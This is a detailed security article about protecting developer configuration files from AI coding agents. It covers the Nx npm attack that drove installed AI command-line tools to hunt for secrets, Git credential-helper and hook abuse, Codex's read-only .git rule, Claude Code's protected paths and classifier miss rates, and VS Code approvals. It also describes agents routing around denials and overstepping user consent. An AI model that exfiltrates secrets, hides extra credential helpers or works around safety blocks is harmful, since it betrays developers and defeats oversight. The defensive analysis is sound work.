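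According to Strumpflohner, one critical mistake was that anyone who gained access to the repository could publish to npm. Nx has since stopped using npm tokens for releases, and a person now has to approve each release with a second factor.

### What the packages did on installation

The first malicious versions appeared at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time on August 26. A user reported the problem on GitHub two hours later, but no one on the team noticed until 9:58 p.m. At 10:44 p.m., npm removed the main packages, which matches Strumpflohner's figure of four hours. Two smaller packages, `@nx/key` and `@nx/enterprise-cloud`, stayed available until 6:20 the next morning, almost 12 hours after their release.

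During installation, the lifecycle script collected environment variables, GitHub and npm tokens, and files likely to contain secrets. If it found a GitHub token, it uploaded what it had collected to a new public repository in the victim's account. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) reproduces the script's code, which exits immediately on Windows, so the victims were macOS and Linux users.

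Some of them had never chosen to install Nx. Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code, installed the latest version of the package just to check its version, so opening the editor that evening could run the malicious script. OSV also lists AI agents and other editor extensions among the less obvious ways a package can be installed.

The script also added `sudo shutdown -h 0` to `.bashrc` and `.zshrc`. `sudo` runs a command with administrator rights, normally after asking for a password. According to the advisory, each new terminal would therefore ask for the password and shut down the machine if the user typed it. Snyk describes the shutdown as immediate, but that would be true only where `sudo` did not need to ask for the password.

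Snyk suggests that the attacker may have wanted to hide the theft as well as cause disruption. If so, triggering a password request in every new terminal was a poor choice, because users would easily notice it. A command with no visible output could have run from the same startup files for months.

The advisory therefore tells victims to check both startup files as well as uninstalling Nx and replacing their credentials.

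### How the script used AI tools already on the machine

The install script looked for three AI command-line tools: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with approval prompts turned off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets. The script then read and uploaded the listed files. The script itself, not the AI tools, changed the startup files.

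Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examined how well this worked, using leaked data from more than 1,000 victims. About half had at least one of the tools installed, most often Claude Code. Many attempts failed because the tool had no credit left, had login problems or needed the user to accept a warning. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini's default limits on folder access stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases, the tool searched only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files.

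The AI tools helped the attacker steal data in less than a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files taken with their help. The whole leak contained more than 2,000, so ordinary code that collected tokens and environment variables stole most of them.

The Gemini result supports using folder limits, because they worked against a real attack that had turned approvals off. The refusals are less dependable, because the attacker changed the wording of the request between versions, and Wiz notes that these safeguards do not respond the same way every time.

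### How many users and repositories were affected

The attack continued after npm removed the packages, because the stolen tokens still worked. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that a second wave was discovered on August 28, when someone began using the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. The figures in the table come from Wiz's later, more complete count.

| Wave | When in 2025 | Effect |
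|---|---|---|
| First | August 26 and 27 | More than 1,700 users had secrets published |
| Second | Identified August 28 | At least 480 accounts had more than 6,700 private repositories made public |
| Third | From August 31 | Two accounts published more than 500 repositories of one organization |

The first figure is the minimum number of people who ran the script, because it counts only users whose data reached GitHub, and the script could also run on machines where it found no GitHub token. Some accounts probably appear in more than one row, since the second wave used tokens from the first.

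Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of August 28, more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories that contained them. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked the tokens itself. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations, and the vast majority did not know they were affected.

### Ordinary edits and harmful ones

Installers and agents often have good reasons to change startup files. Zsh's documentation recommends `.zshenv` for setting `PATH` and other important variables, and `.zshrc` for conveniences such as command abbreviations. An agent that follows this advice when setting `PATH` edits the file that affects the most shells, because Zsh normally reads `.zshenv` even when it runs a script.

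The shutdown command stands out to anyone who opens the file. Many other edits are harder to judge. Suppose an agent wants the web shop's command-line tools to work in every terminal. It could add either of these lines:

```diff
+export PATH="$PATH:$HOME/shop/bin"
```

```diff
+export PATH="$HOME/shop/bin:$PATH"
```

With the first line, the shell searches the shop's folder last, so it runs a program from there only if no other folder has one with the same name. With the second, it searches the shop's folder first. A program called `git` in that folder would then run instead of the real Git, as with direnv's `PATH_add bin`, but here in every project.

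The second form isn't suspicious in itself, since a developer whose terminal keeps starting the old version of Node may need to put the new version's folder first. A reviewer should also ask who can add programs to that folder. Here the folder is inside a repository, so a colleague's commit or an agent's later edit could add one. A folder that only the developer's own installers can change is safer.

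Setting a variable in a shell startup file can cause trouble in other projects, even without hostile intent. An agent might fix the shop's tests by setting `DATABASE_URL` in `.bashrc`, and another project that reads a variable of the same name would then use the shop's database. The setting would apply only inside the shop's folder if the agent put it in an `.envrc` file there.

### What a workspace sandbox would have prevented

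Codex's standard sandbox mode for local work lets the agent edit files only in its workspace, which is usually the project folder. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that package managers that Codex starts inherit the same limits. Claude Code's optional sandbox for shell commands imposes similar limits, and Anthropic gives `.bashrc` as an example of a file that sandboxed commands cannot modify. If an agent had installed the malicious Nx package inside either sandbox, the script could not have added the shutdown command to the developer's startup files.

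The Nx script might still have stolen secrets. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer, so protection against theft depends on the network limits. The script sent its data to GitHub, which many developers allow. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let stolen data leave the computer.

Neither sandbox covers an install that the developer runs in an ordinary terminal or that an editor extension starts. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, although teams can make this an error instead.

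#### A request to leave the workspace

When a task requires something outside these limits, the agent has to ask the user. Upgrading Node in a project mostly involves files in that project, so a request to edit `.zshrc` stands out. The user can ask what the edit does, whether the task needs it, and whether changing a project file would work instead. OpenAI points out that a sandbox also reduces routine prompts, which makes users more likely to read the remaining ones.

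The request is less informative when it concerns a whole command. If the sandbox stops `npm install` from writing to `.bashrc`, Claude Code may ask to run the installation again outside the sandbox. The user then has to decide about a familiar command, but the file it tried to change matters more. That file is worth checking before agreeing, because installing a build tool should not normally require changing a startup file. Some installs fail for harmless reasons, such as trying to write to a cache folder outside the project. Anthropic recommends allowing that specific folder, which keeps the rest of the home directory protected.

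Claude Code's built-in editing tools do not run in this sandbox. In Manual mode, they prompt the user before writing outside the folder where the session started. Startup files are also on Claude Code's list of protected paths.

A dotfiles repository is an exception because it puts the startup files inside the workspace, where an agent can edit them. If the home directory links to those copies, the next terminal runs the new line before anyone has reviewed it. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate tool that can confine all of Claude Code, blocks changes to startup files at the top of the project folder by default. On Linux, it may miss copies in subfolders, so a team that keeps its dotfiles there has to check for missed copies.

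## Git configuration and credential helpers: why Codex keeps .git read-only

A sandbox that confines an agent to the project folder protects `.bashrc`, but Git keeps settings and scripts inside the project, in the `.git` folder. An edit there can make Git run a program the next time the developer commits, pushes or checks which files have changed. OpenAI therefore makes `.git` read-only for Codex, although the agent can write to almost everything else in the project.

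### Where Git finds its settings

Git reads three main settings files, in this order:

| Level | Usual file | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| System | `/etc/gitconfig` | Everyone who uses the machine |
| User | `~/.gitconfig` | All of one user's repositories |
| Repository | `.git/config` | One repository |

If two files set the same option, Git normally uses the value it reads last, so a repository's configuration can override the user's. The `-c` option overrides all three files for a single command. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's `untrusted` approval policy therefore requires approval for Git commands with flags that override configuration.

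Several Git settings name programs, because Git leaves some jobs to other software. `core.editor` names the editor for commit messages, `core.sshCommand` names the program that connects to a server, and `gpg.program` names the program that signs commits. `core.fsmonitor` can name a program that reports which files have changed, and `git status` runs it. Git runs whatever program the setting names, under the account of the person who typed the command.

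Since 2022, Git has by default refused to work in a repository that belongs to another user of the machine, because that user's `.git/config` could run commands. This check doesn't catch an agent's edit, because the agent usually runs under the developer's own account and the files have the expected owner.

### How Git gets a password for a push

Suppose a developer pushes the web shop's code to `https://git.example.com/shop.git`, and the server requires a login. Git looks up the `credential.helper` setting, which on a Mac often looks like this:

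```
[credential]
    helper = osxkeychain
```

Git starts the program `git-credential-osxkeychain` with the instruction `get` and gives it the server's name. The helper finds the token in the Mac's keychain and returns it with a username, and Git sends both to the server. If the server accepts them, Git calls the helper again with `store` so it can save them. If the server rejects them, Git calls the helper with `erase`. If no helper returns credentials, Git prompts the developer for the password.

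If the setting names a different program, Git runs that program instead. Even if the new program doesn't have the token, it can get it by returning nothing. Git then prompts the developer for a password, the developer types the token, and Git passes it to the program to store.

An extra helper is harder to notice than a replacement. Git collects the helpers from all three files into one list, rather than letting later files override earlier ones, and tries each in turn until one supplies a password. After a successful login, it sends the username and token to every helper on the list. One added line in `.git/config` can therefore give the token to a second program while the keychain works as before and the push succeeds. Developers can run `git config --show-origin --get-all credential.helper` to see each helper and the file it comes from.

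An agent can also expose a token unintentionally while fixing a failed push. If the push failed because no credential helper is set, a common fix is Git's built-in `store` helper, which saves the token unencrypted in the home directory. The `cache` helper keeps it in memory instead, for 15 minutes by default.

Docker has the same arrangement, with `credsStore` and `credHelpers` in its settings file. The AWS command-line tool has a `credential_process` setting, which names a command that supplies cloud credentials.

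### Git hooks and the setting that chooses their folder

Git looks for hooks in `.git/hooks` and recognizes them by name. It runs `pre-commit` before a commit, `pre-push` before a push and `post-merge` after a pull that merges changes. Teams use hooks to check formatting or run tests.

Git never commits `.git/config` or `.git/hooks`, and cloning a repository doesn't copy them. Cloning a stranger's repository therefore doesn't install its hooks, but a pull request also never shows that an agent has changed one. The change can go unnoticed on the developer's machine until someone looks for it.

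Teams that want to share hooks put them in an ordinary folder, often `.githooks` or `.husky`, and set `core.hooksPath` to make Git look there. The npm package Husky sets `core.hooksPath` during installation, usually through the project's `prepare` script. Git tracks these folders, so colleagues can review changes to the scripts before a merge. However, the setting that selects the folder is in `.git/config`, where they can't see it.

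### Which folders Codex protects

In the default `workspace-write` mode, Codex can edit files in the workspace without asking, except for `.git` and, if they exist as directories, `.agents` and `.codex`. According to OpenAI, these are read-only, including everything inside them. `.codex` holds the project's settings for Codex, and `.agents` can hold skills.

In submodules (repositories inside other repositories) and worktrees (extra working copies of a repository), `.git` is a one-line text file that gives the location of the real Git folder. Codex keeps both the file and that folder read-only. If the agent could edit the file, it could point Git to a folder with different settings and hooks.

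### When and why OpenAI added each rule

OpenAI built the protection in steps, and for months it depended on the developer's operating system.

| Date | System | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | macOS | `.git` folder becomes read-only |
| November 24, 2025 | Windows | The same rule |
| December 2025 | macOS | `.codex` added |
| January 14, 2026 | Linux | Read-only `.git` added, then withdrawn the next day |
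| January 20, 2026 | Windows | `.git` pointer files added |
| February 17, 2026 | Windows | `.agents` added |
| March 11, 2026 | Linux | New default sandbox that can enforce the rules |
| March 26, 2026 | macOS and Linux | Agent can no longer create a missing `.codex` |

Michael Bolin wrote the first rule in a change titled *feat: make .git read-only within a writable root*. His stated reason was to make Codex's `--full-auto` mode safer. A comment in the change's tests describes the risk of letting an agent work where Git can't restore the user's files, which suggests that backup was also a concern.

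The December change, *feat: if .codex is a sub-folder of a writable root*, came as OpenAI was preparing to let a project carry its own Codex settings. Bolin's comments describe two specific attacks. A bad actor could write a `pre-commit` hook that runs with the user's privileges at the next commit, or change `.codex/config.toml` to give the agent full access the next time it starts. The tests attempt both edits and check that macOS refuses them. Bolin also rewrote the description of the protected folders to say that their files could be used to escalate the agent's privileges.

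The Windows sandbox once kept one of its own files in the project's `.codex` folder. *Commit graph* records that an engineer moved the file in November 2025 because sandboxed commands could overwrite it, which could have weakened the sandbox. Windows gained its rule for `.agents` because another engineer, Eric Traut, noticed it was missing while documenting the protection.

Making `.git` read-only took longest on Linux because Codex's first sandbox there relied on Landlock, a Linux kernel feature. According to *codex-core*, Landlock can't make a project folder writable while keeping `.git` inside it read-only. In January, an engineer tried to protect `.git` in a separate step. The step caused errors on some machines, and *Commit graph* shows that the same engineer removed it about 25 hours later.

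The replacement uses a program called bubblewrap. According to *linux sandbox*, it makes the whole disk read-only, adds the writable folders, and then makes the protected folders inside them read-only again. Bubblewrap became the default in Codex 0.115.0. The `use_legacy_landlock` setting restores the old sandbox, so a team that relies on the `.git` rule should check that this setting is off.

#### Folders that do not exist yet

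Until March 2026, Codex protected a project's `.codex` folder only if it already existed, so an agent could create the folder and write a new `.codex/config.toml` without asking. OpenAI's documentation still says that Codex protects the folder when it exists, but on macOS and Linux the code now also protects it when it doesn't exist yet.

To block a missing folder on Linux, bubblewrap has to put a placeholder there, and a placeholder called `.git` can confuse Git about where a repository begins. *Commit graph* says that since April 27, Codex on Linux has skipped the read-only rule for `.git` and `.agents` when they are missing, while macOS can block them without a placeholder. The Linux exception matters little for `.git` in a normal project, where the folder already exists. In a folder without version control, Codex recommends its read-only mode.

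### What the rule costs

`git status`, `git diff` and `git log` work as usual because they mainly read. A commit has to write to `.git`, so it fails in the sandbox and Codex has to ask the user for permission. The same applies to staging files, creating a branch, fetching a colleague's work and installing Husky, which has to change `core.hooksPath`.

One prompt per commit is a minor inconvenience for a developer who reviews the agent's work before committing it. The prompts are more annoying in a long task with many commits, and with approvals turned off the agent can't commit at all. OpenAI suggests handling such exceptions with rules, which can let particular commands run outside the sandbox.

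A team should check what its hooks run before it allows every `git commit`. An approved commit and its hooks normally run outside the sandbox. If the `pre-commit` hook calls `npm test`, it runs the test command in `package.json` with the developer's full access, along with all the tests, including any the agent has just edited. Codex's protection of `.git/hooks` doesn't prevent this because the hook hasn't changed. It is safer for the developer to read the diff and then commit from an ordinary terminal.

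Codex can also send approval requests to a second agent, a feature OpenAI calls auto-review. The reviewer checks for data theft, credential searches, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. If the review fails or times out, Codex doesn't run the request. Auto-review reduces the number of prompts, but it covers only actions that need approval, and editing `.npmrc` inside the workspace doesn't need it.

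Docker's sandboxes can be stricter still. If a user shares only a worktree with the sandbox, the pointer file leads to a folder that the agent can't see. According to Docker, the agent can then edit files but can't commit, create a branch or check the Git status.

### What the rule leaves open

In its default mode, Codex can edit CI workflows, `package.json`, `.npmrc`, `.env` and the shared hook scripts in `.husky` and `.githooks`. If `core.hooksPath` names one of those two folders, Codex can't change that setting but can still edit the scripts that Git will run.

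Apache Magpie warns of a similar gap in its own setup for Codex. Codex also has hooks, which run commands at set points in the agent's work. Magpie's project setup registers hooks that call a program stored in the repository, where the agent can edit it. Magpie therefore recommends installing a plugin that keeps the program outside the workspace.

#### Repositories below the top of a writable folder

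The rule covers only a `.git` directly inside a writable folder. Bolin's first tests deliberately allowed writes to a `.git` one level further down, and OpenAI's documentation still describes only the top level. But OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, which describes how the company uses Codex internally, shows a configuration that makes all of `~/development` writable. A folder with that name usually contains many repositories, so the rule as documented would let an agent working on one of them change the hooks of another. Developers can avoid this by making only the repositories they need writable, instead of the folder that contains them.

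#### Network access

Commands in the sandbox have no network access by default, so a harmful script the agent runs there can't send a token to an outsider. This limit doesn't apply when the developer later runs a file the agent edited in a normal terminal.

Many users also turn on network access. The course configuration in UT Austin's *agent permissions slides* does so because package installations fail without it. Commands can then reach any server unless the user sets up Codex's network proxy. OpenAI allows expected destinations for its own staff and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

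#### Making more files read-only

Teams can extend the protection with permission profiles, a beta feature. By July 2026, OpenAI had added a way to build a profile on an existing one, which keeps the standard protections. A team could add its own sensitive files like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "careful-edit"

[permissions.careful-edit]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.careful-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
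".github/workflows" = "read"
".husky" = "read"
".npmrc" = "read"
```

The agent can still read these files and propose a change, but its commands can't make the change without approval. It is harder to decide whether to restrict `package.json` in the same way, because agents often have good reason to edit it.

OpenAI warns that if any settings file Codex loads contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally uses the older sandbox settings instead of a profile. UT Austin's course configuration contains that line, so a student who added the profile above to it would get no extra protection.

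### Keeping credentials away from the agent

A read-only `.git` stops an agent from changing the helper setting, but any program running under the developer's account may be able to request a token from the helper the same way Git does. The default sandbox also lets commands read much of the disk, which may include a token saved by the `store` helper.

Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on the computer, whatever the user's settings. On April 16, OpenAI began enforcing rules on macOS and Linux that block Codex from reading files that match a pattern, such as every `.env` file. This probably fixes part of the problem.

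Codex cloud, which runs tasks on OpenAI's machines, instead removes secrets before the agent starts. During setup, the machine has network access and any secrets the team has configured, so it can download private packages. The agent then runs without those secrets and, by default, without network access. Prompt injection can't make the agent reveal secrets that have been removed, and a changed credential helper can't pass them on.

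This works only if the setup phase leaves no copies of the secrets. If a setup script writes a token into `.npmrc` or saves it with Git's `store` helper, the token is probably still on disk when the agent starts. Also, if someone merges a lifecycle script that the agent added to `package.json`, the next task may run it during setup, when the secrets and the network are available. Reviewers should therefore treat setup scripts and `package.json` like CI workflows.

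Removing credentials also prevents the agent from pushing to a private repository or installing a private package that the setup phase didn't download. This is acceptable for most coding tasks, because a person or a separate service can push the finished work.

A developer's laptop already holds their credentials, so keeping them away from the agent takes more effort. A container helps if the user doesn't copy credentials into it. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs in a development container with Codex's sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials.

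## Approval before the edit: sensitive-file rules in Claude Code and VS Code

Codex uses the operating system to keep `.git` read-only, which works because agents seldom need to edit that folder's settings. They often have good reasons to edit `.npmrc`, `.zshrc` or an editor's settings, so blocking every change would interfere with their work. Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) instead check each edit to these files before it happens. In VS Code, the user normally decides. Claude Code also left the decision to the user by default until August 2026, but a second AI model now usually decides.

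### Which files Claude Code protects

In September 2026, Anthropic listed ten folders and 37 file names as protected paths. These are the main ones:

| What they control | Protected files and folders |
|---|---|
| Git | `.git`, `.config/git`, `.gitconfig`, `.gitmodules` |
| Git hooks | `.husky`, `.pre-commit-config.yaml`, `lefthook.yml` |
| Shell | `.bashrc`, `.zshrc`, `.profile` and other startup files, `.envrc` |
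| Package managers | `.npmrc`, `.yarnrc.yml`, `.pnpmfile.cjs`, `bunfig.toml`, `.yarn`, `.cargo` |
| Build tools | `.mvn`, `.bazelrc`, settings for the Gradle and Maven wrappers |
| Editors and development containers | `.vscode`, `.idea`, `.devcontainer` |
| Claude Code itself | `.claude`, `.claude.json`, `.mcp.json` |

Editor settings are sensitive because an editor can run commands for a project. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises developers to check a project's tasks (commands the editor can run), hooks and MCP servers before they trust it. A project lists its MCP servers in `.vscode/mcp.json` or `.mcp.json`, and these servers can start without a separate prompt once the developer trusts the project. If an agent adds a server later, the developer's earlier decision to trust the project may therefore apply to that server too.

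An agent's settings contain the rules that limit it. In Claude Code, `.claude/settings.json` can hold permission rules and hooks similar to Codex's. If Claude could change this file unchecked, it could widen its own permissions, perhaps while trying to fix a blocked command.

Anthropic also limits what a project's settings file can do, because the file may come from a stranger's repository. The file can't start a session in either of the two modes that remove most prompts, and its allow rules apply only after the user trusts the folder. By November, the protected list had grown to include the stored copy of an organization's settings and any settings file the user names when starting a session.

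### What each permission mode does

The result of an edit depends on the session's permission mode, which determines what Claude Code may do without asking. The table compares the results for a protected file and an ordinary file in the same project.

| Mode | Edit to `.npmrc` (protected) | Edit to a CI workflow (not protected) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user | Claude Code asks the user |
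| Accept edits | Claude Code asks the user | The edit goes ahead |
| Plan | A second model decides if available, otherwise the user | Claude Code blocks the edit until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | A second model decides | The edit goes ahead |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses | Claude Code refuses unless a rule allows the edit |
| Bypass permissions | The edit goes ahead | The edit goes ahead |

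The protected list matters most in accept-edits and auto modes, where Claude Code otherwise edits project files freely. It has no effect in bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated containers and virtual machines. In an interactive terminal, Claude Code also stops enforcing plan mode's limits if the user started the session with bypass mode available.

Many people probably use bypass mode elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In those sessions, an agent could change `.bashrc` without anyone checking, unless the user had added a rule or a sandbox.

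#### Why an allow rule does not approve these edits

An allow rule such as `Edit(.claude/**)` normally lets Claude edit matching files without asking. It doesn't do this for protected paths, because Claude Code checks for those before it checks allow rules. The user still gets a prompt in Manual mode, and the second model still decides whether to allow the edit in auto mode.

This order makes sense because people often write allow rules for convenience, long before the agent attempts a given edit. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing any command. If allow rules also applied to protected paths, one broad rule could remove the check from every file on the list.

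When Claude tries to edit the project's `.claude` folder, the prompt can include an option to approve further edits there until the session ends. Claude Code does not save approvals of file changes beyond the session, unlike "don't ask again" approvals for shell commands.

### Why .env, package.json and workflows are not on the list

The September and November lists both include `.envrc` and `.npmrc` but leave out `.env`, `package.json`, `pnpm-workspace.yaml`, lockfiles and `.github/workflows`. `.husky` is on the list, but `.githooks` is not.

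Most of the listed files can affect the developer's machine during or soon after the session. A CI workflow normally does nothing until someone pushes it to the shared repository, and Git records the change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar reason for letting ordinary project edits through, namely that they "are reviewable via version control".

This reasoning applies better to workflows than to the other two files. A command in `package.json` can run before anyone reviews the diff, and a `.env` file that Git ignores never appears in the diff. A team that wants a person to see these edits has to add its own rules.

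In auto mode, the second model also checks workflow changes when Claude commits or pushes. By default, it blocks a change that would make a workflow send a secret to a new destination, or a setup script that would read stored secrets and send them out. Since version 2.1.211, the check has covered every branch. Earlier versions checked only the default branch, so they would have missed changes on temporary branches like those in the Gheist campaign.

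The second model's default rules also cover disabling CI checks, removing a test that guards security, and pointing a registry at an outside server that doesn't fit the task. An agent that removes an ordinary failing test to make a Node upgrade pass may not break any of these rules. Auto mode also doesn't require a person to approve a push, even to the default branch. A later control in the repository, such as GitHub's protected files, is therefore still useful.

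### Adding ask and deny rules

A team can put its own rules in the project's `.claude/settings.json` and commit the file. The web shop's team might use these:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": [
      "Edit(/.github/workflows/**)",
      "Edit(package.json)",
      "Bash(git push *)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Read(.env)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The ask rules make Claude Code prompt the user before Claude edits a workflow or any `package.json`, and before Claude pushes. The prompt appears even in auto and bypass modes. In don't-ask mode, which never waits for a person, Claude Code refuses these actions. The deny rule stops Claude's file tools from reading, editing or creating `.env`.

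Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and uses the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. Claude Code also accepts a rule such as `Write(package.json)` but never matches it to an edit, so rules meant to control edits need to use `Edit` instead.

Claude Code reads `.claude/settings.json` from the folder where the session starts and doesn't look in the folders above it. If a developer starts Claude Code in a subfolder, the rules at the top of the repository don't apply. Organizations can avoid this with managed settings, which administrators deploy to every machine and individual users can't override.

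These rules cover Claude's editing tools, shell commands that Claude Code recognizes as changing a file, and command output redirected to a named file. They may not cover a program that writes files itself. For example, `npm install` can add a package to `package.json` without triggering that file's edit rule. Anthropic recommends its sandbox when a limit has to apply to every process. The team should still read the diff afterwards.

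#### Rules in plain English

Auto mode also accepts rules that the second model interprets. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes soft deny rules, which a user can override by asking for the exact action, and hard deny rules, which no request can override. The second model ignores all such rules in a project's own settings files, because a repository or build script could otherwise add rules that permit its own actions.

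If a team writes its own list without the entry `"$defaults"`, that list replaces Anthropic's built-in rules, so a team trying to add restrictions could easily end up with weaker protection.

An ask rule is better than a plain-English rule for workflow files. Claude Code allows ordinary project edits without sending them to the second model, so a plain-English rule would probably take effect only when Claude commits the workflow or changes it with a shell command.

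### How the second model decides

Anthropic calls the second model a classifier because it sorts actions into allowed and blocked. It receives the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` instructions, and Claude's edits and commands. It does not receive Claude's explanations or tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages.

Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from the classifier so that Claude can't persuade it to approve a bad action. It withholds the tool results because prompt injection usually enters through them. If a fake upgrade guide tells Claude to change the registry in `.npmrc`, the classifier doesn't see the guide. It sees only the user's request for a Node upgrade and an edit that names an unfamiliar server, which should be enough to make the edit look suspicious.

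The same design can cause wrong refusals, because the classifier also can't read the company documentation where Claude may have found the correct registry address. The user can mention the address in the request, or an administrator can add it to the list of trusted services.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage considers the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic published these error rates:

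| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces unnecessary blocks from about one action in 12 to one in 250, but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work because the examples came from real sessions in which Claude was trying to help. It is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

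In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" has not asked it to overwrite the branch's history. The same mistake could happen with sensitive files if "fix the install" is taken as permission to change `.npmrc`, which the user may not have intended.

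None of the three tests measured sensitive-file edits separately, so the miss rate for a bad line in `.npmrc` is unknown. The figures date from early 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic's servers run many of the checks. The safety organization Apollo Research later helped Anthropic test the classifier with artificial attacks on coding sessions. After Anthropic's improvements, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

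### Who reviews the edit when auto mode is the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude Code 2.1.283 extended this to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports the same, based on a November 12 check of the software. Unattended runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules. Users who had already chosen another default keep it.

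For everyone else, a classifier model now makes the first decision about an edit to a protected file. If it approves, Claude changes `.npmrc` or `.bashrc` without prompting the user. A colleague may later see the `.npmrc` change in a pull request, but the classifier may be the only reviewer of a change to `.bashrc`. An ordinary edit to `package.json` or a workflow gets no review at the time. The classifier may check it at the commit, and a person may not see it until the pull request.

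Claude Code still asks the user to approve some of these edits. It asks when Claude tries to write through a link that has an unprotected name but points to a protected file. It also asks when the user's Claude Code settings file is a link to a file in a dotfiles repository and Claude tries to edit that file directly.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and can try something else. The user can find the blocked action in a list and approve it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route when someone denies a request, so the list is worth reading after a long session. Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer method and not to work around the block.

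Developers who want to make these decisions themselves can set Manual as the default. For fewer interruptions, they can stay in auto mode and add ask rules such as `Edit(.npmrc)` and `Edit(~/.bashrc)` for a few files.

#### Is the model a better reviewer than the user?

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed.

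The gap is large, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The test also used obviously dangerous commands. Judging one new line in `.npmrc` is a different task, because a developer may know that the server it names belongs to the company, and the classifier may lack that information.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would explain part of the difference.

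Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test resistance to prompt injection. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. The average success rate in bypass mode was only 0.09%, so the models account for much more of the result than the classifier does. The scenarios involved outcomes such as data theft and fraud, not edits to configuration files.

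The evidence suggests that the classifier is a better reviewer than someone who clicks through prompts. It doesn't show that the classifier is better than a developer who reads a short diff carefully, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### VS Code's confirmation for sensitive files

VS Code has had a similar check since September 11, 2025. Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the notes for that release, explains that an agent could accidentally or maliciously change a configuration file, with immediate effects on the user's machine. By default, VS Code therefore asks for approval before an agent edits dotfiles, files in common system folders or files outside the open project. Microsoft later patched gaps in early versions of this check, according to GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025).

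Users can extend the check with the setting `chat.tools.edits.autoApprove`, which pairs file patterns with `true` (edit without asking) or `false` (ask first). The web shop's developers could add these patterns:

```json
{
  "chat.tools.edits.autoApprove": {
    "**/.github/workflows/*": false,
    "**/package.json": false,
    "**/.env*": false
  }
}
```

Snowflake's *Permission modes* gives a longer list of the same kind of patterns for the company's own coding agent. By default, the agent requires approval before editing anything in `.git`, JSON files in `.vscode`, `package.json`, `package-lock.json`, `.env` and several types of project file. A team could use this list as a starting point.

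VS Code saves an agent's ordinary edits to disk before the user reviews them, so a tool may read a changed file before the user decides whether to keep or undo the edit. For sensitive files, VS Code shows the approval prompt before it saves the edit, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*.

#### When VS Code does not ask

Whether VS Code asks before an agent edits a sensitive file depends on the session's permission level. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three levels for sessions with Copilot. Manual permissions, the default, follows the user's approval settings. With Assisted permissions, a model assesses each action, and VS Code asks the user about any the model doesn't approve. Allow all skips the prompts, including those for sensitive files.

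Copilot sessions that work in a separate worktree always use Allow all. The worktree keeps the agent's edits away from the developer's main copy of the project but doesn't limit what the agent can reach on the machine. A team that relies on the sensitive-file prompt should therefore check whether its developers use worktree sessions. Claude and Codex sessions inside VS Code have their own permission modes.

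A saved approval for the exact file can also remove later prompts. If someone permanently approves edits to `.env` to fix one setting, an agent may change the database address months later without another prompt. Approving one edit at a time is safer for sensitive files.

VS Code's approval check for sensitive files covers supported editing tools, but a script that the agent runs can write to the same files. Microsoft states that the check is not "a guarantee against changes from commands and other tools". VS Code also tries to detect when a terminal command writes to a file, but by default it requires approval only for writes outside the project. Microsoft describes this detection as limited and recommends a sandbox or container for high-risk work. Claude Code's ask and deny rules have much the same weakness.

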